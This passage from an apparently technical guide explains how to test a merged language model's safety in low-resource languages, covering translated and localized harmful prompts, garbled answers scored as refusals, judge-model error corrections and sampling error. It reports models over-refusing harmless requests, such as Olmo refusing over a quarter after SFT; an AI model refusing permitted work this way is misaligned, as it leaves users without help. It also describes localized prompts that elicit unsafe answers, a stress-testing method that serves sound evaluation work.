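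They worked only in English, and the election step could be a problem for a language expert because it keeps a change only if the weight already mattered in the base model. That may be reasonable for Korean, which most base models handle fairly well. But if the base model barely knows a language, training may have had to make new weights important, and the method would discard those changes. The examples for the safety expert would probably also have to include harmful prompts in the target language, because Liang and colleagues found that poorly resourced languages share fewer safety neurons with English.

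## Testing a merged model in the target language

A merged model can refuse harmful requests well in English but poorly in Bengali, or get a low unsafe rate in Bengali because it rarely answers. A team therefore needs several tests in the target language and should run them on both the merged model and the models that went into it.

### Which models to compare

| Model | What to learn by comparing it with the merge |
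|---|---|
| Base model | Whether the result is safer than the model the team started from |
| Language expert | How much safety the merge added, and how much language ability it cost |
| Safety expert | Whether the team needed to merge at all |
| Mixed-data model | Whether one ordinary training run would have done as well |

All five models should get the same test prompts, system prompt and generation settings. The team should also run the harmful prompts in English, since merging sometimes reduces refusals there. It should keep the final test prompts out of the search for merge settings, because the best of 100 candidates will look better than it is on the prompts used to select it.

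### Harmful prompts, translated and local

A translated prompt set such as MultiJail lets a team compare its results with published ones. Speakers of the language should correct the translations, because machine translation can soften harmful wording, and softened prompts would make every model look safer than it is. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) found this softening when they translated safety data into Hausa, and their editors had to restore the harmful wording.

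Even a correctly translated question may describe a situation unfamiliar to speakers of the target language. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used LoDNA, a dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, to test whether this matters. Native speakers corrected a literal translation of each harmful question, then rewrote it to fit local life. The researchers gave both versions to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured the probability of stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" or its equivalent in the target language.

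That probability averaged 1.05% for the literal prompts and 1.15% for the local ones. Local wording raised it slightly in Hausa (from 3.57% to 3.95%) and lowered it slightly in Amharic (from 0.18% to 0.16%). A model can also refuse with different wording, so a low probability here doesn't mean that it complied. The figures give no sign that local prompts are consistently harder or easier to refuse.

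Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, also got mixed results in 60 languages. They replaced the harmful phrases in English prompts with blanks, had a language model translate the templates, and filled the blanks with either generic terms or local groups, institutions and events. Five of seven leading open models gave fewer unsafe answers to the local versions than to the generic ones, but Apertus-8B gave more (12.2% against 10.1%).

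When the team kept the wording fixed and changed only the filled-in terms, the two versions succeeded about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful requests that worked in at least one version worked in both. Local prompts therefore reveal different failures, though not necessarily more, so a test of a merge should include both kinds and report them separately. It should also include several variants of each prompt, because Neuwinger and colleagues found that a single filled-in version missed about half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer.

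*AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,000 ready-made prompts for each of ten African languages, based on scenarios from countries where people speak the language. A language model wrote the scenarios and prompts in English, and native speakers checked them and corrected the machine translations. The prompts therefore cover local subjects, but they may miss phrasing that a native speaker would choose. Raters found about 85% of the Wolof scenarios plausible, compared with at least 98.9% for the other languages.

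### Harmless prompts that look harmful

A model that refuses everything has an unsafe rate of zero, so a team also needs harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones to detect over-refusal. In one Swahili pair from AfriGuard, the harmful prompt asks for a fraudulent email that impersonates the UN refugee agency in Goma, and the harmless one asks how to register a charity there.

Neuwinger and colleagues built their harmless prompts by filling the same templates with innocent terms. They then trained several chat models on refusals and helpful answers in many languages, first with SFT and then with DPO. Each cell gives the unsafe rate on harmful prompts, then the share of harmless prompts refused, averaged across languages:

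| Chat model (2026) | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% / 4.5% | 1.7% / 14.1% | 2.0% / 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% / 2.7% | 4.3% / 28.4% | 2.9% / 19.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% / 10.3% | 3.0% / 13.4% | 1.4% / 6.3% |

SFT did very well on Olmo by unsafe rate, but the model also refused more than a quarter of harmless requests. A safety expert trained with SFT could make a merged model over-refuse too. If it does, a short DPO stage on the expert may help more than a smaller safety coefficient, since DPO reduced over-refusal on all three models with little loss of safety.

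The harmless prompts need checking too. Fluent speakers who reviewed a sample for Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, compared with 91% of the "harmful" ones. Some of the measured over-refusal may therefore be reasonable caution. A team should have at least two speakers review each harmless prompt and drop those they dispute.

### Language ability, and why garbled answers count as safe

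Besides multiple-choice tests of reading and knowledge, the team needs open questions with known answers, and speakers to read the replies.

Poor writing also distorts the safety results, because a judge usually labels an answer unsafe only if it contains something harmful. The distortion can be large, as Lemofouet and colleagues found when they tested Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on 500 harmful Hausa prompts before and after safety training, with Google's Gemini as the judge. The last column gives a score from 0 to 100 for the writing in the answers to harmful prompts.

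| Model (Qwen2.5 7B, 2026) | Harmful prompts "refused" | Harmless prompts refused | Writing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Hausa training | 100% | 9.6% | 2.1 |
| SFT on 3,000 corrected examples | 100% | 40.5% | 23.8 |
| SFT on those plus 7,000 machine-translated examples | 100% | 24.5% | 35.0 |
| The same 10,000 examples, SFT then DPO | 100% | 11.0% | 3.6 |

The untrained model's perfect score is meaningless. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, it gave a muddled description of the shop, which counted as a refusal. The score also depends on what the judge is asked to decide. Aziz and colleagues asked their judge whether each answer was a refusal, and by that measure the same Qwen model refused only 28.8% of harmful prompts in six other low-resource languages. The languages and prompts differ, but the difference in definition probably explains much of the gap.

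The harmless column deserves some caution because two of the reported figures can't both come from the same labels. Lemofouet and colleagues count a partly helpful answer as half a point, so a model that refused only 9.6% of harmless prompts should score at least 45% for helpfulness, but they report 25.6%.

Fluent answers can also mislead the judge. When asked about *dahu*, a Hausa food made from millet, one of the trained models described an organization that looks after animals, and the judge rated the answer as helpful and high in quality.

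Native speakers who read the LoDNA answers found several kinds of breakdown. Qwen2.5 drifted into Chinese and Japanese when asked questions in Amharic, and a model adapted to African languages inserted Bible verses into its Twi answers. A language detector can catch many of the language switches, and counting repeated phrases can catch loops. It is harder to check automatically whether the model understood the question. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) therefore includes human labels for comprehension as well as for harm and helpfulness, and finds that comprehension was the main obstacle in Yoruba.

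Azime and colleagues use a set of labels that suits a merge well:

- appropriate help with a harmless request
- appropriate refusal or redirection
- harmful help
- unjustified refusal
- accidental failure to help, because the answer is garbled, irrelevant or in the wrong language
- mixed or unclear

Suppose the language expert responds to 100 harmful prompts with 30 harmful answers, 60 refusals and 10 garbled answers. The merged model gives 20 harmful answers, 20 refusals and 60 garbled answers. The unsafe rate falls from 30% to 20% across all answers, but rises from 33% to 50% among those a reader could understand. A team should report both rates and the share of garbled answers.

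Testing in the target language matters for the models that most merging studies use. On AfriGuard, Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for handling risk in English and 32 in the African languages. Its score for language quality was 74 in English and 8 in the African languages.

### How far to trust a judge model

Few teams can have people read every answer from every candidate merge, so most use a judge model. Some judges leave answers unlabeled. Azime and colleagues tested three commercial models as judges and counted how often each one blocked or failed a judgment. For harmful prompts in African languages, the rate was 71% for Claude Fable 5, 36% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Dropping the missing labels would remove mostly harmful prompts from the test, so the team has to get those labels from another judge or from people.

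Judges that do answer can disagree widely. Shin and Hwang's two judges put the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, at 55.9% and 14.7% unsafe in Swahili. They must have disagreed on at least 41% of the answers, and on each of those one of them was wrong. Shin and Hwang also compared the judges with human labels on 50 answers per language:

| Language | Gemma 3 27B agrees with humans | Qwen3Guard agrees with humans |
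|---|---|---|
| Korean | 88% | 100% |
| Bengali | 80% | 86% |
| Telugu | 76% | 86% |
| Swahili | 64% | 70% |

The annotators read GPT-5's Korean translations of the answers. A translation can tidy up a garbled answer or lose a harmful detail, so Swahili speakers might have labeled some answers differently. With only fifty answers, the 70% is also uncertain by about 13 points either way. The two judges' Swahili scores differ by only three answers. Overall agreement also doesn't show whether a judge tends to label harmful answers safe or safe answers harmful. If 70% of the answers were safe, a judge that labeled everything safe would be right 70% of the time.

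Suppose such a judge is right 70% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers, and a merge cuts the true unsafe rate from 40% to 20%. Of every 100 answers before the merge, the judge flags 28 of the 40 unsafe ones and 18 of the 60 safe ones, for a total of 46. After the merge, it flags 14 of the 20 unsafe answers and 24 of the 80 safe ones, for a total of 38. The reported unsafe rate therefore falls only from 46% to 38%, although the true rate has halved.

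Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction for this:

true rate = (reported rate + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Here, s is the share of unsafe answers that the judge labels unsafe, and c is the share of safe answers that it labels safe. In the example, (0.38 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.4 gives back 0.20. The team estimates s and c from answers that people have also labeled.

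The correction removes the bias but enlarges the random error, because it divides by a number below 1. For example, suppose a test has 315 answers with a true unsafe rate of 20%, and another 200 human-labeled answers, half of them unsafe, are used to estimate s and c. Lee and colleagues' variance formula then gives the corrected rate a margin of error of about 23 points either way with the 70% judge, and about 9 points with a 90% judge. If speakers instead labeled 200 randomly chosen test answers, the margin would be under 6 points. For a final test of this size, it is therefore better to have speakers label the test answers themselves. The judge is more useful earlier, for narrowing down many candidate merges.

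The judge's errors can also differ between the models being compared. Suppose the language expert and the merge both have a true unsafe rate of 30%, and the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe answers from either. Suppose it also catches 90% of the expert's unsafe answers but only 60% of the merge's, because the merge's answers are less clear. The measured unsafe rates would then be 34% for the expert and 25% for the merge, a nine-point difference caused entirely by the judge's errors.

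Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences in judges' error rates between two models answering biology questions. On the quantity s + c − 1, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, one judge scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on the other's. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates could give a confident result in the wrong direction.

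The human-labeled sample should include answers from every model, and the labelers shouldn't know which model wrote an answer or how the judge labeled it. Azime and colleagues report that reviewers agreed with 87% to 96% of their judge's labels in Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. But the reviewers were asked whether they agreed with the judge's label, which may have raised the figures. Aziz and colleagues' judge matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 answers. When it was wrong, it more often labeled a non-refusal as a refusal than the reverse, which makes models look safer.

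### Sampling error

Even with perfect labels, a few hundred prompts give only a rough estimate. The standard error of a rate p measured on n prompts is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate of 31% on 315 prompts, this is 2.6 percentage points, so the 95% range is about 5 points either way.

The difference between two models is even less certain. Suppose merge A is unsafe on 98 of the 315 prompts (31%) and merge B on 79 (25%). If each had answered its own random set of prompts, the 6-point difference would be uncertain by about 7 points, and B's lead could easily be due to chance.

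Using the same prompts for both narrows the range, because some prompts are hard for every model and cancel out in the comparison. Only the prompts on which the models differ matter. If b counts the prompts where only A is unsafe and d those where only B is, then

standard error of the difference = √(b + d − (b − d)²/n) / n

If both merges are unsafe on 70 prompts, A alone on 28 and B alone on 9, the standard error of the difference is 1.9 points. The difference is 6 points, with an uncertainty of under 4, so B is very probably safer. Pairing helps less when the merges fail on different prompts, and it doesn't correct a judge's errors. Variants made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so ten versions each of 30 requests give less information than 300 separate requests.

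Results for single kinds of harm are much noisier. Shin and Hwang's module-wise merge of Llama gave unsafe Swahili answers more often than the base model did, by 10 percentage points on misinformation and 9 on weapons. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 29 prompts on misinformation and 22 on weapons, so the increases are a net three and two answers. That is too few to show that the merge made the model less safe on those subjects, but it is a reason to write more prompts about them.

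### Models that detect harm but don't refuse

If a merged model complies with harmful Bengali requests, it may have failed to recognize them as harmful, or it may have recognized them and answered anyway. To find out which, the team can compute Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness direction from well-resourced languages and score harmful and harmless Bengali prompts along it. The usual measure of separation is the AUC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

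Aziz and colleagues found AUCs above 0.85 in most of their 23 languages, including some where the model refused fewer than half of the harmful prompts. If a merged model also has a high AUC but a low refusal rate, giving the safety expert more weight may be enough to make the model refuse the harmful prompts it already detects. If the AUC is near 0.5, extra safety weight will probably make the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. Matched pairs make this a stricter check than unrelated harmless prompts, which a model might tell apart from the harmful ones by topic alone.

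Harmfulness detection can also be repaired without changing any weights. Aziz and colleagues set a threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each target language. They then strengthened the harmfulness direction for prompts above the threshold and removed that direction for the rest. In the six low-resource languages, this widened the gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

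Oppong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They measured how much of the English difference between harmful and harmless prompts remained in each African language, and found less than 10% for nearly every model, except for Llama in Swahili, at about 27%. Even a small difference can be enough to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, so the two results are partly compatible. But for Swahili in Qwen2.5, they found a slight shift in the wrong direction, which is hard to reconcile with good separation. The results may conflict because the studies used different prompts and Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, found that Qwen2.5 14B separates the two kinds of prompt poorly in Bashkir and Tajik, so a team should measure detection in its target language.

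### Release, retune or collect data

| Test results | Decision |
|---|---|
| The unsafe rate is clearly below a limit set in advance, on translated and local prompts; over-refusal and writing are about as good as the language expert's | Release the merge |
| The safety expert refuses well in the language, but the merge doesn't | Retune with more safety weight or more safety layers |
| The merge refuses many more harmless prompts or writes much worse than the language expert | Retune with less safety weight, or retrain the safety expert with DPO |
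| The safety expert itself complies in the language, and detection is weak | Collect safety data in the language |
| The merge passes on translated prompts but fails on local ones | Collect local safety data |

If the safety expert passes every test on its own, the team can release it without merging. If detection is good but the safety expert still complies with harmful requests, editing activations is worth trying before collecting data.

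"Clearly below" means the whole 95% range is under the limit. A 5% limit therefore allows at most eight unsafe answers out of 315. None of Shin and Hwang's merges would pass in any of their four languages. The right limit depends on the product and its other safeguards, such as a filter on requests.

A team collecting data can start with refusals that already exist in other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues found that their training improved safety in languages absent from the training data almost as much as in those it covered. Local data can also help, though the format matters. Azime and colleagues fine-tuned a small model for African languages on their prompts and answers, and its score for handling risk in those languages rose from 50.5 to 73.9. When they trained it to state a safety label and category before each answer, the score fell to 38.5. The team can retrain the safety expert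 on the new data and merge again, as long as it keeps the test prompts and any variants made from the same templates out of the training set.
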